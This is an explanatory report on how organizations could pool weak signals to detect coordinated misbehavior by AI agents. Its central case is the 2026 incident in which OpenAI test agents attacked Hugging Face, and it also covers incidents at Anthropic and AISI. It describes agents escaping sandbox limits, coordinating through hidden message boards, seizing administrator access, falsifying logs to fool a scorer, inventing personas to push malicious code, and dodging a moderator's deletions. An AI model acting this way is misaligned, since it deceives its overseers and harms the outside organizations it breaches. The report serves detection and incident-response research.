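# Pooling Weak Signals of Coordinated AI Misbehavior Across Organizations

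## What scattered signals are and what pooling can add

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies run agents in large numbers, and one group can interact with the systems of many organizations within days. When a group does something its operators never authorized, each affected organization may have only part of the evidence. Pooling means gathering those parts and examining them together. Computer security teams, drug regulators and health departments have pooled evidence about other hazards for decades, but the practice is new for AI agents.

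In a hypothetical case, a freight company rents an agent to check invoices. One Monday an administrator notices a service account, "invsync-k7", that nobody remembers creating, and assumes a colleague set it up as a backup. Over the preceding weekend, a firm that hosts software packages received 400 requests for packages that do not exist, each with a long garbled name, and an engineer there blames a customer's broken build script. A university library finds three dozen new entries in its public link shortener, takes them for spam and deletes them. Each guess is reasonable, but the package names and the deleted links all contained the string "invsync-k7", because one group of agents was using them to share the password to the freight company's account. Anyone with all three records could find this with a text search, but each organization has at most one, and the library has already deleted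 its own.

### Terms

An *anomaly* is an observation that departs from what an organization expects and whose cause is not yet known. The account, the requests and the links are all anomalies. Each is also a *weak signal*, an anomaly that, taken alone, is better explained by something harmless than by misbehavior. A *local explanation* is the harmless explanation an organization gives for its own anomaly, based on its own evidence. *Coordinated AI misbehavior* is unauthorized action by several agents, or several running copies of one agent, whose actions depend on one another or serve a common end. A *pooling body* is any group that receives reports from many organizations and analyzes them together, such as a government office, an industry association or a few volunteers. A *linking identifier* is a detail, like the account name above, that shows two reports concern the same actor.

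"Anomaly" and "weak signal" describe what an observer knows, while "incident" and "near miss" describe what happened. An *incident*, as used here, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a boundary it was meant to keep. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The freight company had an incident as soon as an agent opened an account without permission, although its administrator had only a weak signal of it. If an agent had then tried the password on the payroll system and failed, that would have been a near miss.

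Laws and databases differ on what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act are based mainly on harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, before any harm occurs. A pooling body that collected only reports of harm that had already occurred would receive none of the three reports in the invented case.

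### Three ways agents can act together

The most visible signals are messages that one agent writes for another to read. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders could study a different board in more detail. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., September 2026), published on collusion.wiki, analyzes about 18,000 posts that agents left on public wikis, most of them on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site. The agents traded answers to a timed research task and ways around the restrictions on their computing environment. When one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

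An observer can read almost everything agents write on a public board, along with times and usernames. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that researchers recognized the posters as agents by their speed, that about half the accounts had names suggesting OpenAI, and that server logs led to Microsoft cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. The agents' step-by-step reasoning remained inside OpenAI, so the researchers had to guess at motives. If the agents had used a private channel, the researchers would have seen traffic at most.

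Agents can also coordinate without sending messages, through traces they leave in a shared system. One agent leaves a result in a cache, folder or database, and another finds it and builds on it. This is called stigmergy, a term first applied to termites, which build nests by responding to what other termites have already built. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this unasked. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a storage space that the instructions presented to each agent as its own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no instruction mentioned anyone else. When the storage was shared, both agents in the pair reached the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. They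 never did so when each had private storage with the same interface. Removing an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting", reduced the number of runs in which one model's agents read each other's entries from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

Here the visible evidence is a record of reads and writes, usually held only by the operator of the shared system. Each entry looks like ordinary saved work, and in the experiment no entry carried an author's name. Even complete logs can mislead. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a number under the name "eighth_term". One of them read the other's value, judged it incorrect and submitted its own. A simple count of cross-agent reads would treat that accident as coordination. There is also no sharp line between saved work and direct messages. On DseWiki, the agents began posting lists of useful links in late May and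 explicit messages to one another in mid-June.

The remaining form is parallel conduct, in which copies of one model make the same choice without communicating because the same option stands out to each of them. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. For example, two people who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studies this conduct with a game. Copies of a model took a four-question quiz, each with only some of the answers in its private notes. The rules forbade sharing answers, but all the copies could write on a common wiki. It had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to guess the exact page title to read another copy's note. Averaged over five models, the rate at which a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading another copy's page rose from 17% with 2 copies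 to 56% with 128. For one model, Qwen3-8B, about half of all the titles chosen were the question's own wording.

The copies in this game still share their answers through a common page, so only their choice of meeting place happens without communication. How much of the collusion that choice explains depends on the size of the group. For groups of up to 16 copies, a calculation from the behavior of pairs predicted the collusion rate to within a median of 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted because copies also responded to what many others had written. Real cases will probably also mix coordination with and without communication.

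To an outside observer, parallel conduct looks like the same odd act in many places, with no message, common account or shared file connecting the acts. An ordinary fault in a widely used model looks the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such faults. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and a changed instruction in May 2025 led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Thousands of people saw similar misbehavior within days, although no copy was cooperating with any other. A common factor like the update or the changed instruction is a *shared cause*.

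Knowing which models behave alike does not settle whether they are coordinating or share a fault. Tan and colleagues found that copies matched page titles most often with copies of their own model, but a fault in one model's training would also make its copies behave alike. Finding the same conduct in models from different companies does not rule out a shared fault either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links shared components to correlated outputs, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how the analyst defines independence and on which models and questions are compared. A better clue is whether the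 acts fit together. In the quiz game, one copy posts where another looks, whereas a flattering chatbot gains nothing from other flattering chatbots. An organization that sees only one act cannot check whether it fits with others.

### Who holds which evidence

The need to pool signals depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization governs every agent, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on open infrastructure with no central authority. In the first setting, the organization can, in principle, search its own logs. In the other two, failures can arise from interactions beyond any single organization's controls.

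The table divides the evidence among five kinds of holder. It draws on Ezell and colleagues' list of the records an investigator would need, and on *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which examines what traces an agent leaves under different arrangements.

| Holder | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, outputs and reasoning traces on its own service; model versions and change logs | Effects on other people's systems; agents built on rival models; sessions of customers whose contracts rule out data storage |
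| Deploying company | Its agents' tasks, permissions and tool use; files and screenshots on its own machines | What the same model does for other companies; the model's internal records, if a vendor runs the agent |
| Cloud or software supplier | Traffic, accounts and billing across many customers; patterns across clients, if it sells the agent as part of a product | What the agent's task was and what its operator had allowed |
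| Victim | Logins, altered files, strange posts and server logs on its own systems | Who ran the agent, why it came, and who else it reached |
| User | The request, the visible result, and the accounts and permissions the user granted | Most steps in between; every other user's session |

The developer's row comes closest to a full account, but events in 2026 showed that it can fall far short. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) finds that warning signs appeared inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face but did not force anyone to interrupt the agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki posts only after Reuters had published the story, and that the company argued the industry has no standard for such disclosures. When an openly downloadable model runs on private hardware, the developer may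 have no record at all, and Bollinger and colleagues note that no third party can then see what the agent does.

A supplier sees activity across more customers but has less information about what that activity means. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, confirmed a break-in to one customer's assets during the Hugging Face attack. A supplier's records can show which account an agent entered, but the agent's reasons are in the developer's logs. The deploying company knows what it asked its own agent to do but can't see anyone else's agents.

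Victims may have very little evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described a high school teacher's chemistry wiki on which agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, writing their database queries into a public log. The teacher would have no reason to connect the wiki edits to the Vanderbilt log. Users do notice problems that monitoring software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though each person saw only one service, and only from the outside.

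In September 2026, matching traces across websites helped investigators find more agent activity. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, Reuters) reviewed the work of six sets of investigators. Many had searched elsewhere for strings of data and usernames from the German wiki, or for activity around the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. All the investigators Reuters spoke to counted more than ten further sites, though their totals differed and Reuters could not verify every claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that most of the finds were a handful of posts, which volunteers could read without learning who ran the agents. These searches came months after the activity and started from thousands of posts that had already been found. A pooling body would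 have to work from a handful of posts to the group behind them while the agents were still active.

### What other fields have solved, and the order of the work

Four existing practices each cover part of this task.

- Computer emergency response teams take in reports of break-ins, exchange technical details such as network addresses under rules of confidentiality, and warn others who may be exposed. They have largely worked out how to match reports by linking identifiers and how to circulate a warning.
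- Drug safety monitoring collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and looks for pairs of drug and reaction that appear together more often than the rest of the database would predict. It has found a way to draw leads from incomplete reports when nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug.
- Disease surveillance counts cases by time and place and compares them with the usual level, often before a laboratory has confirmed a diagnosis. Its contribution is a set of tests for when a local rise is larger than ordinary variation.
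- AI incident reporting gathers accounts of AI failures and sorts them by cause and harm. It has produced public archives and a working vocabulary, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the archives depend on public or volunteered information and lack agents' logs, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near misses.

The work has seven steps, which the invented case can illustrate. The pooling body first sets a threshold low enough to include an unexplained account, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. It then has to obtain the reports, so it must give the library a reason to keep its strange links and send them in. Next it matches the reports, here through the string "invsync-k7". It tests whether chance would be likely to produce the match, or that many similar reports. It rules out a shared cause, such as a faulty update that makes every copy of the invoice agent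 open spare accounts and request missing packages. Then it warns the freight company to close the account, and others to search their records for the same string. The last step is to test the system, ideally before anyone needs it, by planting made-up reports among real ones and measuring how many the analysts connect and how long they take.

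## The OpenAI and Hugging Face case: who saw what, and when

Staff at OpenAI noticed parts of the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in three times before it happened: around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5, 2026. Hugging Face then caught the intruders without knowing whose they were. Four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the two companies discovered they were investigating the same event. The fullest record is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Outside investigators saw almost nothing from before July 7, so the history of the early warnings relies largely on OpenAI's account.

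### Notes in a package store, May and June

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. The login let agents write files as well as read them.

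On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that its task did not include. It saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. Agents had been leaving stray files in Artifactory since April 20, five weeks before anyone at OpenAI is known to have seen the notes.

The first known sighting came around May 26, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain how the team interpreted the sighting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next emergency, in July, did not know the board existed or understand what the messages meant.

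Agent activity also reached Hugging Face's systems before the July attack. On May 26, agents in a separate OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed online. The agents used tokens to create a private dataset and two small relay programs on Hugging Face's servers, and asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July attack. Hugging Face's account of the attack begins in July.

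The missed sighting in May also affected training. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to June 11. That model had access to Artifactory and the notes earlier agents had left there, and it later did most of the attacking. If OpenAI had closed the board within two weeks of the May sighting, the model would have started training without access to it.

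### The port sweep and the outage, June 27 to July 7

On June 27 a security monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which one machine tests many others for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

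Their explanation was accurate but incomplete. The agents were hacking as part of a hacking test, but their activity had already gone beyond it. The previous evening, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators and had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI's account of the incident first mentions an unauthorized user among the findings of July 5. On June 29, two days after the advice to let the run continue, agents first ran their own commands on the Artifactory server, using a plugin they had installed.

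The volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. The next day, responders found the unauthorized user, unauthorized storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

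The event was handled as a break-in to one server, and by that standard the response was quick and fairly thorough. Rebuilding the server also erased the agents' message board as a side effect. Responders had already identified the board on June 27, but OpenAI's incident response leaders still did not know of it on July 5, so nobody in charge was asking whether the agents would build another. The agents regained internet access on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new board the same day, this time writing their messages as folder names.

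### The attack and its discovery at Hugging Face, July 8 to 16

The attack left traces at several organizations. On July 9 agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal's cloud, and used it as a base. They also found a leaked login for a user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept stolen data and attack files there. On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal its secrets, and by that afternoon agents could run commands on the company's machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

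OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning during these evaluations, and its security tools raised no alarm that led to an investigation until July 19. Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security records, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals revealed the break-in. In effect, the company pooled its own weak signals. The attackers had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that an earlier warning may not have reached a responder promptly, although the company does not say so.

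Investigators at Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the hijacked application on Modal. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The investigators first tried to analyze the material with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. They then completed the analysis in hours using an openly downloadable model on Hugging Face's own machines.

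On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or an open model that had none. The announcement described the method of attack in general terms, without account names, server addresses or other details that another organization could have searched for in its own records.

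### How the two investigations met, July 17 to 20

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the intruder had come from OpenAI.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests made with Artifactory's permissions, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud stores and took full control of a machine in its research cluster.

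Responders made the connection after tracing the agents' attack material to the account on Organization 1. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and they asked Hugging Face to rotate (cancel and replace) them. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them during its own response, and that its investigators had come across the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

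The three matches differ in strength. Two unrelated intruders can pick up the same leaked credential, and the agents had found many of theirs in public places, so OpenAI describes the matching credentials as making a common incident possible. The hostname is much harder to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. The storage account showed that both companies were looking at the same staging area. Together, the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

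The discovery was partly luck, because OpenAI had asked for help with a clean-up, not for a comparison of evidence. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role the next day, July 21. By July 28, its review had found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and the company was notifying the services' owners.

The table compares the timing of each earlier signal with two dates: July 11, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and July 20, when the companies made the connection.

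| Signal | Distance from the breach, July 11 | Days until the connection, July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees notes and internet access, around May 26 | about 46 days before | about 55 |
| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | 14 days before | 23 |
| Break-in to Artifactory found, July 5 | 6 days before | 15 |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure, July 16 | 5 days after | 4 |

### What the independent investigators found

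METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the agents' conduct at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days the team spent on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They had planned on two days, but the first data proved incomplete. OpenAI had initially selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it searched for the name of the storage area that held the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. In all, the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, along with a copy of the board.

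Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board.

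Hugging Face, working from commands and server logs, had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the correct flag but believed that an automated scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hugging Face had reconstructed most of the attack but could not see this misunderstanding, because the evidence of it was only in OpenAI's records.

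Even those records were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified commands or results in about 7% of the examined transcripts (at least 96). An agent could make the log show one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, meant to fool the scorer rather than people. More skillful falsification would have been harder to notice. A body that pools agents' logs would need to compare them with records the agents could not alter, such as the victim's server logs.

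The investigation also has limits that affect how much weight its figures can bear:

- OpenAI set the scope at June 26 to July 13 and excluded its own detection and response, so the investigators did not test the company's account of who knew what.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note it, no removal mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their editing decisions.
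- They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart.

The rough counts are probably sound, because they come from a near-complete copy of the board. Claims about what the agents intended are less reliable, since they depend more on which examples the AI assistants chose.

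### Which earlier connection was possible

The best opportunity to combine the evidence was inside OpenAI, between July 5 and July 7. By then one team had seen the notes and the forbidden internet access, another had traced a port sweep to agents using the same board, and a third had found that someone had taken over the server. Together, these observations would have shown that agents in separate runs had been passing messages for nearly eight weeks and had repeatedly found ways around the limits on their access. The people deciding whether to resume the evaluations did not know this, but they could have learned it by putting the three teams' records together, without a report from another company or any statistical analysis.

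It is less clear whether this would have changed their decision. The July 5 responders already knew that agents had seized administrator control, and OpenAI still restarted the tests two days later. The company had also never seen agents carry out this kind of attack before, so the sightings looked less alarming in July than they do now. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in its public summary the same day. "Could have" is hard to dispute, but "should have" depends on what a careful person would have expected of these models before the attack, and knowing the outcome biases that judgment.

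OpenAI also calculates, in hindsight, that its present monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behavior in its retrospective reviews. The result therefore shows that the monitoring can recognize this attack, but it is weaker evidence that it would recognize a different one.

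The May 26 activity on Hugging Face offered a much weaker opportunity to detect the problem from outside OpenAI. In principle, Hugging Face could have reported a set of leaked tokens that someone was using to build relay programs, and OpenAI could have found the same tokens in its traffic. But Hugging Face would first have had to notice a handful of small actions among the ordinary use of a very large platform. The two companies would then have needed a reason to share information about an event that had caused no visible problem.

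Linking the attack to OpenAI was more realistic on July 16 or 17. Hugging Face says it had already extracted technical traces of the attacker from the logs. If the Artifactory hostname was among them, sending it to likely owners or to a trusted intermediary could have identified OpenAI within hours. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have had it by then.

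OpenAI could also have discovered the connection by itself on July 17. Its server held the message board, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of the messages and files there related to the attack. Searching that server for Hugging Face's name would very probably have revealed the connection, but OpenAI lacked a reason to search. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents built on a security-research tool, and OpenAI had found its own security-test agents in control of a server less than two weeks before, but other organizations run such tests too. Only someone who knew both facts and was willing to suspect the company's own agents would have thought to look.

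Making the connection on July 17 would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out on July 13, but it could still have stopped agents from taking over part of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19. Halting the evaluations before July 8 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What other organizations found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic identified it. Anthropic reached two of the three victims,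 and neither had noticed anything.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months, but staff found it within about a day once they knew from another company's announcement what to look for. This is a look-back, a search of old records prompted by a new warning.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Four of the six runs attacked the same real company because the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The company could easily have mistaken four similar intrusions by similar tools for a coordinated campaign.

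In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Malicious packages are a routine problem for PyPI, so removing this one was sensible. But the removal gave nobody reason to suspect an AI company's test, and those who handled the package did not learn its origin.

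The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its case through a live alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system on July 28 through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all since July 25. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so its figures do not measure how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use.

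Some of the agents' targets had become suspicious on their own. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it, but the project's maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. One agent had also left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer didn't need to know any of this to judge the code. AISI could connect the agents' actions because it had the logs of every run, and it has since begun auditing older evaluations for similar behavior.

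Anthropic made a further disclosure on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behavior, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web-reading tool. The company judged the real-world effects minimal. It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, but it had briefed the White House and notified the relevant government agencies. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, named the State Department and Philadelphia's police among the organizations involved.

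EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 visa applications, one in May and nineteen in August. The State Department had processed none of them when they came to light. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes the applications to Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was testing on tasks at randomly chosen websites. During the same tests, the model told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved killing. It left the contact field blank, and the message was marked as spam. Anthropic found the tip only in late September, while rechecking test results, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

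Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity evaluations, and these applications were made during tests of ordinary web tasks. A wider search in July would have found at most the one from May, because the other nineteen came after the review. A retrospective review covers only the records and dates that the reviewers choose, and has to be repeated as new runs accumulate.

These accounts contain no evidence that the runs were cooperating. Giving one model similar tasks is enough to explain twenty similar forms. The agencies, though, would have had trouble establishing even that the applications and the message had a common origin. The State Department had a batch of unusual applications and the police had an anonymous message. No known credential, address or account name linked the two, and only Anthropic's test logs recorded both.

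## Why each organization explains its own anomaly away

An organization that blames an odd log entry on a colleague or a spammer is usually right. Harmless causes are much more common than coordinated misbehavior, so after one observation that fits both, the harmless explanation should still be much more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising odds given new evidence, shows how much more likely it is and how that changes when many organizations compare what they saw.

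### When dismissal is correct

Suppose the odds that a coordinated action is under way start at 1 to 10,000. During a coordinated action, each organization has a 30% chance of seeing a certain oddity, such as a service account that nobody remembers creating. Without one, ordinary mistakes still produce the oddity at 10% of organizations. The oddity is therefore three times as likely with coordination as without it (0.30 ÷ 0.10), so by Bayes' rule one sighting triples the odds, making them 3 to 10,000. An organization that fully investigated every such oddity would investigate more than 3,300 harmless ones for each one that occurred during a coordinated action.

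An organization that looks and finds nothing also supplies evidence. Its silence is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 7/9, times as likely with coordination as without. If 100 independent organizations look and *k* of them see the oddity, then:

odds of coordination = (1 ÷ 10,000) × 3^*k* × (7/9)^(100 − *k*)

| Sightings out of 100 | Factor from sightings | Factor from silence | Odds of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
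| 10 | 59,049 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 to 1.1 billion |
| 25 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | about 0.55 to 1 |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 470 to 1 |

We would expect 10 sightings from chance alone and about 30 from coordination. Ten sightings are therefore strong evidence against coordination, and the odds of coordination exceed their starting point only once the count reaches 19. Each additional sighting nearly quadruples the odds, because it replaces a factor of 7/9 with a factor of 3. Going from 25 sightings to 30 multiplies the odds by about 850.

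A pooling body that counted only the reports it received would badly misjudge the evidence. Ten reports, with the 90 silent organizations left out, would seem to favor coordination by about 6 to 1. The body needs the *denominator*, the total number of observers, including those with nothing to report. Twenty-five reports from 50 organizations would give odds of about 158,000 to 1 in favor of coordination, while the same 25 from 200 organizations would give about 150 billion to 1 against. Silence counts only if the organization checked, so a library that deleted its strange links unread should be left out of both the reports and the denominator. The calculation also assumes that the observers are independent, so it would not hold for 30 customers of one faulty supplier.

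### How warning signs become routine

Organizations also dismiss anomalies that deserve more attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers first found hot-gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for such damage, but they analyzed it, found what looked like a safety margin and kept flying. Each safe return made the next damaged ring easier to accept. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Working from NASA's records and interviews, she concluded that the engineers had mostly followed the rules. The danger signs had seemed weak or routine, or had come mixed with reassuring ones, such as flights with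 no damage at all.

A safe flight is some evidence that the damage is tolerable, so the engineers had some reason to accept it. Their mistake was to assume they understood the anomaly because earlier flights had survived it. An administrator who finds a second unexplained account may reason the same way because the first caused no trouble.

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied how disasters develop across several organizations. He compared the official inquiries into three disasters: a slide of coal waste at Aberfan in Wales, a collision at a railway crossing in Hixon, and a fire at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man. He found that each followed an *incubation period*, when events that contradicted accepted beliefs about the hazard accumulated without anyone noticing or understanding them.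 Officials tended to discount complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, local people had complained for years about the waste above the village school before it slid in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

Turner also noticed that a familiar problem can be a decoy that draws attention away from a less familiar one. The hacking test was such a decoy at OpenAI on June 27, when staff attributed the port sweep to it and let the run continue. Turner and Vaughan both started from disasters, however, so their work shows how people come to overlook warnings but doesn't show how often an overlooked anomaly turns out to be harmless.

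The volume of alerts makes matters worse. Some of the best measurements come from medicine, where software reminds doctors about tests and drug risks. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Security staff do different work, but they also see many alerts that reveal no problem.

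An overloaded team usually starts with the problems that have done visible damage. That is sensible for most purposes, but it puts weak signals last because they have done no visible damage yet. When teams divide responsibility by system or by customer, no one may be responsible for a pattern that spans two teams' areas.

### Why a meeting may not help

People who hold different pieces of evidence do not necessarily combine them when they meet. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, all four members read that candidate's bad points, but each read only some of the good points. The candidate looked weak to each member, although the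 group together had the full description. Only 18% of these groups chose the strongest candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew, and they did better when they mentioned more of the facts only one member held. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites the same meta-analysis for the point that groups tend to keep the option most members preferred before they began talking.

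Three companies that meet to discuss their anomalies would probably each arrive with a harmless explanation and quickly agree that nothing is wrong. They would do better to exchange records before anyone offers an explanation. Their task would still be harder than the students', because the experimenters had made sure the combined facts contained a right answer.

### SolarWinds, 2020

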